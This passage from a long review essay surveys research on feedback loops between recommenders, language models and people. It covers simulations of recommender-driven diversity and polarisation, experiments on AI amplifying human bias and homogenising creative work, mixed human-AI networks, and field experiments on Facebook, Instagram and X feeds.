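The effect on collective demand depends on the recommender and the domain. On Amazon, full adoption of SpectralCF raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95. When adoption rose from 0.2 to 0.8, coffee purchases rose 36%, while purchases of every other item in a sample fell, with electrical outlets down 86%. On Last.fm, the most popular music gained hardly any new listeners, and its extra plays came mainly from people who already listened to it. ItemKNN also brought new listeners to niche artists.

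Barlacchi and colleagues revise the part of the paradox that concerns individual diversity. At every adoption rate, the average individual Gini coefficient rose month after month, meaning that individual diversity fell. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is an illusion produced by comparing adoption rates only at the end of a run.

"Illusion" seems too strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the coefficient rises over time from 0.50 to 0.60 when nobody follows the recommender and from 0.40 to 0.50 when everybody does. Individual consumption becomes less even in both cases, but it still ends up more even with the recommender than without it. Measuring the recommender's effect therefore requires comparing people with and without it at the same date. A field experiment in online retail by Lee and Hosanagar, cited in the 2025 study, found the same pattern of higher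 individual and lower collective diversity.

The fall over time must also have a cause other than the recommender, since the simulated rates include zero. One possible cause is the rule for choosing without the recommender, which draws 80% of a customer's options from what is already popular with everyone or with her. This creates a feedback loop without any AI. Another is the measure itself. If a listener with constant tastes plays three artists once each, her coefficient is 0, but if she later reaches 50, 30 and 20 plays, it is 0.2. The coefficient may therefore rise partly because the histories get longer.

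Individual diversity on Amazon rose clearly with adoption in the 2025 study but only mildly in the 2026 study. The 2025 study kept only customers who bought something every month and retrained the recommenders on the most recent four months of data. The 2026 study included less regular customers and retrained on a longer history. Neither study establishes why the results differ, but the 2025 study lists retraining frequency as something still to test.

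### A reader and a news site

Purchase records don't show what people believe, so researchers who study polarisation have to add a rule for how content changes opinions. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, did this for one reader of a news site. Her opinion on some issue lies between −1 (fully against) and +1 (fully in favour), and every article is either −1 or +1. In one of their simulations, each article changes her opinion as follows:

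new opinion = 0.15 × initial opinion + 0.70 × current opinion + 0.15 × article.

Seeing a headline is enough to shift the reader's opinion, even if she doesn't click on the article. She clicks on a favourable article with probability ½ + ½ × opinion and on an unfavourable one with probability ½ − ½ × opinion. The site first shows her one article of each kind. After that, it shows the kind with the higher share of clicks so far 95% of the time and the other kind 5% of the time.

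The table applies the equation to a reader who starts at 0.30, mildly in favour. In run A she clicks on the first article but not the second, and in run B she does the opposite. From the third article on, the table shows only the more successful kind of article.

| Article | Run A | Opinion afterwards | Run B | Opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 (click) | 0.41 | +1 (no click) | 0.41 |
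| 2 | −1 (no click) | 0.18 | −1 (click) | 0.18 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.32 | −1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.42 | −1 | −0.09 |
| 5 | +1 | 0.49 | −1 | −0.17 |
| 6 | +1 | 0.54 | −1 | −0.22 |
| Long-run average | | 0.60 | | −0.30 |

With the articles in this order, the clicks in run A have a 46% chance of occurring and those in run B about a 10% chance. In the remaining cases the click shares are tied and the site picks at random. In run B the click share for favourable articles stays at zero until the site shows another one, which it does once in 20 times, and she clicks on it. By then her opinion has usually turned negative, so she really does prefer unfavourable articles. Some runs switch back later, but most settle on one side.

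Cutting the return link shows that the loop causes the split. If the site picks articles at random, her long-run average opinion is 0.15 whatever she clicks on. She clicks on 50% of randomly picked articles, compared with 77% of articles in run A and about 64% in run B, so the site gains clicks whichever way it moves her opinion.

More randomness reduces the effect but also reduces clicks. When the site shows the less successful kind of article 5% of the time, a reader who starts at exactly 0 ends at an average of +0.45 or −0.45 and clicks on 70% of articles. When it shows that kind 25% of the time, she ends at +0.25 or −0.25 and clicks on 56%. Her opinion moves a little over half as far, and the site loses more than two thirds of the clicks it had gained over random selection.

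Rossi and colleagues model a single reader, so the split appears between runs of the simulation. A thousand such readers, each with a separate feed, would divide into two camps even if they all started with the same opinion and never spoke to each other.

### A feed with viral videos

In a newer model, users share a platform and can affect each other's feeds. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users of a video feed with 21 possible stances, from −1 to +1. The recommender scores each stance for each user. Half the score comes from that user's own likes and viewing time, and half from the stance's share of everyone's recent likes. At low values of one setting, the recommender picks stances almost at random, and at high values it nearly always shows the user's top-scoring stance.

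When opinions started balanced around the middle, strict selection polarised them. At the highest settings, the average distance from the mean opinion grew by about 34%, and a measure of extremism (the average squared opinion) grew by about 69%. But at an intermediate setting, one stance sometimes went viral. In one such run, a nearly neutral video stance of 0.1 collected over 100,000 more likes than any other. It acted as a single message to all users, and their opinions gathered between 0.1 and 0.2.

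A population that started out polarised became less polarised at every setting. Davidson and Ye suggest that strict selection pushes a balanced population towards a distribution like the polarised population's, so the same recommender can raise or lower polarisation depending on where opinions start.

The drift to extremes depends partly on Davidson and Ye's assumption that viewing time rises with the product of the user's opinion and the video's stance. A user at 0.2 therefore watches 55% of a video that matches her opinion exactly but 73% of one at the extreme of +1. They justify this assumption partly by citing Rossi and colleagues' finding that extreme opinions increase engagement, but that finding also comes from a model. Likes work against the drift, because users are most likely to like a video close to their own view. If real viewers also spent most time on such videos, strict selection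 might polarise them much less.

### A chatbot that repeats its users' opinions

The lock-in model in the previous section represented beliefs as numbers. Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, with 100 agents that each ran on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, and stood in for people. They took four topics from a Reddit debating forum:

- whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016
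- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether *Citizens United*, a US Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after a second cancer diagnosis

In each round, every agent consults an "authority", which is another copy of the same model. The authority reads the agent's belief and beliefs from the rest of the group, then replies with a belief in under ten words. The agent's instructions describe the authority as an expert and state how much to trust it. The agent then rewrites its belief. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scores every belief from 0 to 1, with the two ends representing opposite stances.

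On all four topics, the beliefs gathered near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, they began in two clusters with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues found similar results in eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs.

They present these results without a control, such as a run with no authority or with one that cannot see the group's beliefs, so it is hard to say how much the loop contributed. An authority that averaged balanced opinions would answer near 0.5, so feedback alone doesn't explain why the group ended at an extreme. The prompts may explain part of it, because the authority was told to choose one existing belief and the agents were told to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. The language model may also lean towards one side of each question, and asking 100 copies of it to reconsider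 200 times could bring out that lean even without any exchange of beliefs.

The absence of real people matters for the same reason. A hundred copies of one model are less varied than a hundred people, and these copies were told to treat the authority as an expert. People can ignore a chatbot, argue with friends about what it told them, or trust it less after a mistake. The agents also received no new evidence about their topics, so the simulation shows convergence but doesn't test whether the shared belief would survive contrary evidence, which lock-in also requires. Qiu and colleagues name this as a task for later simulations.

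The setup also differs from the training loop that motivated the study. The authority gets the group's current beliefs through its prompt and is never retrained, so it is more like a live vote count than a chatbot whose developers update it every few months.

### Personal feeds and shared answers

Rossi and colleagues' equation shows why separate feeds can push people's opinions apart, while a shared answer brings them closer together. Take two readers whose opinions start at 0.30 and −0.60, a gap of 0.90. If both see the same articles, the gap shrinks to 0.45 in the long run, whatever those articles are. It would close completely if each reader's initial opinion didn't keep pulling her back. If the first reader instead sees only favourable articles and the second only unfavourable ones, they end at 0.65 and −0.80, and the gap grows to 1.45.

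Personalisation polarises people under two conditions. The content must move each person further in the direction she already leans (or leans by chance after a few clicks), and her reaction must make the system send more of the same. A recommender can be personalised without meeting either condition. LightGCN calculated a separate list for each customer, but because it recommended only the most popular items, it made customers more alike.

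A shared answer can also fail to bring people's beliefs closer, for instance if they don't trust it. Users also may not share the same chatbot. Qiu and colleagues expect that adapting chatbots to individual users would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Each user might then become fixed in a different belief, preserving disagreements that a common chatbot would have gradually removed.

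### From a sufficient mechanism to a real population

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern. Rossi and colleagues show that a population could split with no hostile groups, no false news and no contact between readers, as long as the feed learns from clicks. This counters the claim that polarisation must have some other cause, but it isn't evidence that such feeds have polarised any actual country.

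Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, consider the main achievement of simulated markets to be showing that large-scale patterns can arise from interaction and feedback without a matching shock from outside. They also warn that many combinations of settings can reproduce the same facts, so a simulation can match the data without containing the right mechanism. For example, sales could become more concentrated because of retraining, because customers copy one another, or because a product has improved.

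The results are most doubtful where they depend on how people respond to the system. In both studies by Barlacchi and colleagues, the adoption rate is the same for everyone and never changes, so customers don't become less likely to accept a recommendation when it is repeated. Recommendations also can't change how much people buy, because the size of every basket comes from real records. The 2025 study lists price, brand loyalty and the wish for novelty among the influences it leaves out.

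Better evidence would come from comparing a simulation's predictions with data not used to build it, and from changing a real system to see whether people respond as predicted. The Amazon records allow only a limited version of the first test. They contain the same customers' purchases during the simulated months, but those customers were presumably seeing Amazon's own recommendations. The records don't include those recommendations, so the real adoption rate is unknown.

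## Experiments with people and with mixed groups of people and AI agents

Experiments observe real people instead of simulating their behaviour with rules. Researchers can control an AI system's output, show it to some people and not others, and measure how their judgements change. They can also add AI agents to a group of people and see whether the group reaches a different outcome than it would have without them.

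### How a model enlarges a small bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people that tested whether a model trained on slightly biased judgements would make other people more biased. In the main task, participants saw 12 faces, each somewhere between sad and happy, for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the displays were more sad, so anyone who answered "more sad" more than 50% of the time was biased.

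The experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people judged 100 displays each. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers. On new displays, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people judged 150 displays alone and showed no overall bias (49.9%). In 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers were now "more sad" 56.3% of the time. The figure rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

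The average shift in the third stage was 0.84 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. Participants gave their initial answer to each display before they saw the network's, so they can't have been copying it and had instead learned to see the faces as sadder.

The network exaggerated the bias because its training data were inconsistent. The first group's answers were correct only 63% of the time. If a set of answers is unrelated to the faces but 53% of them happen to be "more sad", the most accurate strategy is to predict "more sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers of this kind, and it classified every display as "more sad". When they instead trained a network on correct answers with 3% of them switched to "more sad", its bias was only 3 percentage points.

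They then replaced the network with people. A second group studied the first group's answers and then judged further displays. This group called 54.8% of the displays "more sad", not significantly different from the first group's 53%. Another 50 people saw the second group's answers and learned no detectable bias.

The network's answers were more biased than the human ones, and participants also knew which source the answers came from. To separate these two influences, Glickman and Sharot tested two more groups of 50 people, with the source falsely labelled.

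| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" answers (percentage points) | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 | 11% |

The label mainly affected whether people changed their answer after a disagreement. They did so in about a third of disagreements if they thought the other side was an AI, even when it was really a person. The bias they learned depended on both the source and the label, and the effect of the label emerged only over time. The human partners leaned towards "more sad" by only about 5 points and the network by 15, so the comparison doesn't show that people learn less bias from a human than from an equally biased AI. The second row suggests that a person who answered as the network did would also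 pass on some of the bias.

### Accurate advice

The same kind of learning can make people more accurate. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of 100 moving dots were travelling to the right. Participants worked with three simple programs for 30 trials each. One was always correct, one overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points, and one was right on average but made large random errors.

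With the biased program, people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects were about 0.3 standard deviations. In follow-up experiments, 50 people used only the biased program for five blocks and another 50 used only the accurate one. The effects were larger, with the biased program adding 5.0 points of bias and the accurate one reducing error by 3.6 points. The program with random errors was as far from the truth on average as the biased one, but it produced no detectable change in people's bias or accuracy compared with the start.

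Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found that the two had influenced them equally. This gives some support to the lock-in model's assumption that users fail to discount what they have absorbed from an adviser.

To test a system in public use, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for portraits of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. They then asked 100 people to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces that differed in race and sex. The white man's share of choices rose from 32% to 38% among people who briefly saw the generated portraits, and went from 28% to 27% among those who saw abstract patterns instead.

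### The missing return link

Glickman and Sharot did not test a complete feedback loop, although they call their result one. They trained a network on human answers and found that it influenced a new group of people, but they did not train a second network on that group's answers. In the other experiments, the programs for the dot task followed fixed rules, and Stable Diffusion did not learn from the participants.

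The bias was 3.1 points in the first group, 15.3 points in the network and 6.3 points in the last group, where it reached 11.4 points by the final block. One round therefore multiplied the bias by between two and four. As a rough guess, if every further round did the same, the network would eventually classify every display as "more sad".

The bias might not keep growing so fast. The network exaggerated a bias in inconsistent answers but passed on a bias in consistent answers almost unchanged. People who follow the same network may come to agree with each other more, and a network trained on their answers would then add less bias. The bias might then level off before reaching the extreme, though it would not disappear. Practice could also weaken it, since participants who judged displays alone lost their initial bias after the first block.

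### One assistant and many writers

A shared AI assistant can raise the average quality of people's work while reducing its variety. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had people write short stories and gave some of them access to ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among the less creative writers. But those stories were more similar to one another than stories people wrote unaided.

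In an interview for PsyPost's *New study on AI assisted creativity reveals an interesting social dilemma*, Doshi and Hauser describe the result as a conflict between private and public interest. Each writer gains by using the AI, but if everyone uses it, there are fewer new ideas overall. They point out that they fixed the prompt and didn't let writers converse with the model, so a writer could not steer it towards something unusual. The experiment shows the effect of many writers relying on the same AI, but it contains no feedback loop, because no story influenced the model or another writer.

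Later work has found the same narrowing, though not everywhere. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites a study reporting that ChatGPT reduced the diversity of ideas in brainstorming. How people divide the work with the AI matters. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compares three ways of dividing creative writing. In one, the AI produced both the ideas and the text, and people only reviewed and accepted the output. This was efficient, but interest, variety and the writers' sense of ownership suffered. People had a larger role in the other two.

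In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) added a feedback loop, in which later participants could see the ideas of earlier ones. More than 800 people from over 40 countries saw ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before proposing their own. A high share of AI ideas increased the diversity of the group's ideas but did not make individual ideas more creative, the opposite of Doshi and Hauser's result on both counts.

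The two experiments' results may differ because their comparison groups differed. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers worked separately, so they could not influence one another's stories. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw other people's ideas even without the AI, which can also make a group's ideas more alike. Adding ChatGPT's ideas introduced material that the participants were not already sharing. Whether an assistant homogenises a group therefore depends partly on how much its members already copy from one another.

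### Stories in mixed networks

In mixed-group experiments, AI agents are members of the group. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) set up 5 × 5 grids. At each position, a person or a copy of the language model GPT-4o chose a story from neighbouring positions, elaborated on it and passed the result on. This continued for 25 rounds, with a new person at each human turn. Every grid started from the same story, in which John can't find his key because his cat is playing with it indoors.

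Shiiku and colleagues compared stories from a network of people, a network of GPT-4o agents and a mixed network. A separate group of people rated the stories for creativity on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.57 for the AI-only network, 2.48 for the human one and 2.33 for the mixed one. The researchers also measured diversity by how little the wording of different stories overlapped. Average diversity was highest in the AI-only network (0.88), followed by the mixed network (0.86) and the human one (0.82). But diversity fell over time in the AI-only network and rose by about 0.10 in the mixed network, which ended with the most varied stories.

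The stories suggest how this happened. People kept John, the cat and the keys in their stories, while GPT-4o dropped them and drifted towards a narrow set of themes, with words such as "cosmic" and "celestial". In the mixed network, the agents added new material and the people preserved some of the old, so the stories ranged between the people's themes and GPT-4o's.

Each condition in this study appears to have been a single network, since 25 positions over 25 rounds make 625 contributions, the number Shiiku and colleagues report for the human and AI-only conditions. The mixed network was about 41% human, rather than half human as they describe it, because 254 people took part and the number of calls to GPT-4o implies 371 AI contributions.

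Their larger study, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, used 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents. Mixed networks again had the highest collective diversity and, unlike the mixed network in the smaller study, were also highly creative. People in mixed networks wrote more varied stories than people who interacted only with other people. The group's conference summary, *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, reports that AI agents were also more diverse when they interacted with people. A network that combined different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, gained some of the same advantage. The advantage may therefore come from differences in how members write, which adding a second model can partly provide.

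People were the least varied writers in the smaller study. This seems to conflict with *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), in which chains of human writers produced lower-rated but much more varied stories than chains of AI writers. The starting point probably explains much of the difference. In the 2026 study, writers invented a story from a prompt, whereas Shiiku and colleagues gave everyone the same finished story, and people tended to keep its characters. Two stories about John and his cat score as similar on a measure based on wording, even if their plots diverge. Revision also narrowed the gap in the 2026 study, where diversity fell by 0.11 in the human chains and rose by 0.02 in the AI chains between the first draft and the second revision.

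It is easier to test whether variety is useful when a task has a correct answer. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups tried to guess a hidden word. Mixed groups of people and AI agents performed best, and their guesses stayed highly varied. This is consistent with variety helping a search, but it doesn't prove that variety caused the success.

### Opinions in mixed networks

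In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) used a similar 5 × 5 grid to study opinions on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. One half of the grid held supporting statements and the other half held opposing ones. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the statements there and at neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would be most likely to agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. Participants didn't know which statements came from an AI.

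One network contained only people (200 in total), and another was half people (100) and half agents running on Grok-4-Fast, a language model from xAI. Gaubert and colleagues also ran a network of Grok agents 21 times. Another language model scored every statement as +1 (supporting), −1 (opposing) or 0 (neutral or mixed). The researchers measured polarisation as the variance of these scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. A grid that starts with 14 supporting and 11 opposing statements has an initial polarisation of 0.99.

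| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Final correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only | 21 | 0.36 (average) | 0.33 (average) |
| Half people, half Grok | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Polarisation fell in all three conditions, and the mixed network ended with the least. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI agents might bridge opposing views by writing statements that combine them, but they call the finding preliminary. Their confidence interval for the Grok-only average (0.22 to 0.49) implies that single runs typically differ from that average by about 0.3. If single runs of the other networks vary as much, chance could easily produce the 0.25 difference between the human and mixed networks.

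The instructions also pushed every network towards agreement, because participants had to express the group's likely view rather than their own. When Gaubert and colleagues told the Grok agents to give their own opinion, average polarisation after eight rounds was 0.57. How an operator prompts AI agents could therefore affect a network's polarisation about as much as whether the network consisted of people or agents did in this experiment.

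Polarisation can also fall because one view disappears, as opposing statements did in the mixed network, leaving mostly supporting and neutral ones. A grid with 18 supporting statements and 7 neutral ones would have a polarisation of 0.20, which is less polarised than the start but also more homogeneous. The measure doesn't distinguish between cases where opponents were persuaded and cases where their statements were lost in the rewriting. No participant in this experiment changed their mind, since each person contributed only once, but the statements changed as they passed from one person to the next.

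### Partly random bots

The agents in these networks produced fluent text, but much simpler programs can also help a group. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions. Players had to choose colours so that no two neighbours had the same one, and they earned more if their whole network solved the puzzle quickly. In most networks, bots filled three positions.

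Such a game can get stuck even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dev stand in a line and can each choose red or blue. Ada and Dev are red, and Ben and Cleo are blue. If Ben switches to red, he stops clashing with Cleo but starts clashing with Ada, so he gains nothing. Cleo is in the same position with Dev. But if Ben switches anyway, for no reason, Ada now has a clash that she can fix by turning blue. The line is then blue, red, blue, red, which solves the puzzle.

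The bots usually chose the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, but depending on the network they chose at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis also varied whether the bots sat at central, peripheral or random positions. Centrally placed bots with a small amount of randomness cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%, and they helped most when the puzzle was hard. Shirado and Christakis found that these bots also changed how people played with one another, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' own neighbours.

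Here, AI agents prevent a group from settling too early. In terms of the feedback rule, the bots add small disturbances that the players' own corrections can turn into an improvement. The players still do most of the solving, and a bot that always moved at random would keep creating new clashes for them to repair.

### Accuracy, position and disclosure

Randomness helped in the colouring game but not in the dots task. In the colouring game, a random move can lead to a better arrangement, and players can see whether it has removed a clash. A random error in an estimate of moving dots gives people no useful information. An added agent's accuracy matters most when others will learn from its answer, and its randomness is useful mainly when the group can check the result.

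Tsvetkova and colleagues describe experiments with a group-formation game, among them *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*, in which mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots. The bots had learned from human behaviour but used information less efficiently and adapted more slowly than the people in their groups. A bot that plays like an average person at the start of a game can hinder the group once the other players have changed strategy.

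The best position for a bot depends on the network and the bot's purpose. In the colouring game, a few players had many connections, and bots in those positions could disturb a large part of the network. In games where people decide whether to contribute to a common good, Tsvetkova and colleagues report that a few hidden bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation, especially if they are spread out to meet many different people rather than clustered around the same players. In other experiments, however, well-dispersed hidden bots produced no improvement.

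A bot can also help by changing who is connected to whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,024 people in 64 networks who repeatedly chose whether to contribute to the common good. When bots intervened in players' choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end, although cooperation in such games usually declines. This worked better than adding bots that only took part as players.

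Whether people should know that an agent is a machine depends on the setting. In the faces task, the "AI" label made people defer more, which is useful if the AI is accurate and harmful if it is biased. But in cooperation games, people tend to cooperate less with partners they know are bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that the colouring bots still reduced conflicts when players knew about them, and that the bot that suggested new partners succeeded while openly identified as a bot. Disclosure seems to do least damage when the agent's usefulness doesn't depend on people treating it as human.

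### Longer exposure and repeated training

Unlike the faces experiment, the mixed networks studied by Shiiku and colleagues and by Gaubert and colleagues contain closed loops. A person rewrites a text, an AI agent reads it and produces another, and a later person reads that. People's texts reach the AI agents through the prompt, as in the chatbot simulation by Qiu and colleagues, so these loops do not involve retraining.

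They also don't give people the time they need to adapt. Someone who contributes to a network once can't become dependent on an AI agent, grow tired of its style or stop trusting it after a mistake. Participants in the faces task did interact with the same network 300 times, but Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the learned bias lasts.

Artificial tasks make results easier to interpret but harder to apply elsewhere. In Scientific American's *Pushy AI Bots Nudge Humans to Change Behavior*, the biologist Iain Couzin, who was not involved in the colouring study, praises its simplified design because the experimenters controlled exactly who was connected to whom. But few people have a personal stake in the colour of a dot on a screen, and Gaubert and colleagues chose red meat as a topic to avoid a highly divisive political one. People who identify with one side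 of a dispute may reject a conciliatory statement that a stranger in a grid would readily pass on.

Researchers could extend the faces experiment to test the full loop. They would train a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first, have a new group work with it, and repeat this for several rounds. A parallel series with a frozen network would show how much retraining adds. Each series would need several independent copies, because a loop that amplifies small early differences can produce a different result each time. The Music Lab experiment, for example, ran eight separate populations side by side.

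## Evidence from social media feeds and chatbot use

Social media feeds and chatbots reach millions of people who already have political loyalties, settled habits and other sources of news. To find out whether feeds polarise users, researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to altered feeds and then surveyed their attitudes. They have mostly studied chatbots through records of what people said and wrote, which make it harder to establish cause and effect.

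### Ranking by engagement

Many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this amplifies hostility between groups. People react quickly to threats, status and insults to their own side. These reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than slower, reflective ones, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mostly from them. It then shows more posts that provoke such reactions, which become new training data.

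Ranking may also change what people write, even when the ranking system isn't retrained. Users can see which of their posts get a response, and Lerman argues that they adapt their style to match. Brady and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this on Twitter, where users whose outraged posts had earned more likes and shares went on to express more outrage.

Lerman also cites work by Milli and colleagues, who found that ranking for engagement can amplify divisive content while leaving users less satisfied. But her own paper is an argument and contains no new measurements. Even if ranking favours hostile posts, it could have little effect on people's attitudes, and testing that requires an experiment.

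### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics working with Meta ran three large experiments around the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one with more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, some of them saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order chosen by the platform's algorithm.

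Users who were given a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

In another experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from users' feeds, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. In the third, they reduced content from politically like-minded sources. Neither change shifted political attitudes, according to the summary accompanying the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Removing reshared posts did slightly reduce what people knew about the news.

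These null results rule out only effects large enough for the researchers to have detected. For affective polarisation, Guess and colleagues estimate that the smallest detectable effect was about 0.03 standard deviations. Boxell and colleagues estimate that affective polarisation in the United States rose by 1.08 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or about 0.026 a year. An effect slightly too small to detect could therefore equal a year of the national rise. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the experiment excludes only a large and rapid effect and could have missed a small one that builds up over a decade.

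### Reranking hostile posts on X

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may offset each other. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of hostile political posts. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed on X and reordered it within about three seconds, without the platform's help.

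Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes how a language model picked out the political posts and then checked each one for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

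The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. After three days with an unaltered feed, participants spent seven days in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first (727 people), the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the second (529 people), it inserted hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

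Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with roughly three years of change in these feelings in the United States. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals running from close to zero to more than 4 degrees. Northeastern University's account of the published version also gives about 2 degrees in each direction.

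The two effects are nearly equal, although the first treatment changed exposure about four times as much as the second. An inserted post may affect people more than a missing one, but the intervals are so wide that the difference could also be chance. Participants who saw more hostile posts also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling. This effect had faded by the survey on the day after the experiment, and the researchers did not test how long the change in warmth lasted.

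Neither treatment significantly changed how often people used X, how long they stayed, or what they liked and reposted, so a platform might be able to demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. Although political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, hostile political posts attracted no more than milder political ones. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that an engagement-based ranking could still spread hostility by promoting politics in general. This is a weaker claim than Lerman's, that the system learns to favour outrage in particular.

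The experiment tests how what people see affects how they feel, which is one part of the feedback loop. It does not establish whether their changed feelings led X to show them different posts.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own feed ranking and found that switching feeds had an effect in only one direction. In the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, the researchers paid 4,965 active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

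The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive figures for the political attitudes mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 |
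| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.124 | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 | +0.002 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last. None of the effects of turning it off are.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted posts by political activists and demoted posts by news organisations, whose share of the feed fell from 27% to 11%. At the end, 11.7% of users who moved to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If both groups were shown chronological feeds, conservative accounts would supply 60% more of the posts for those who had used the algorithm.

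This is the most direct evidence of a return link in any of these field experiments. The algorithm shows an account, the user follows it, and the list of followed accounts then determines part of what the user sees, even after the user turns the algorithm off. If most Facebook users had built their lists this way before 2020, a chronological feed would have removed only part of the algorithm's influence, and the null result would be less surprising.

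The explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default. The asymmetry remained after weighting the two groups to match on age, education and other characteristics, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. The data on followed accounts also cover only 556 of the users who started on the chronological feed.

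Whether the shift counts as polarisation depends on whose views changed. The shift appeared mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If that pattern is real, Republicans moved further from Democrats on policy without liking them any less. But the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, and the direction of the shift reflects one platform's ranking in one summer.

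### Politics, other media and the user's own choices

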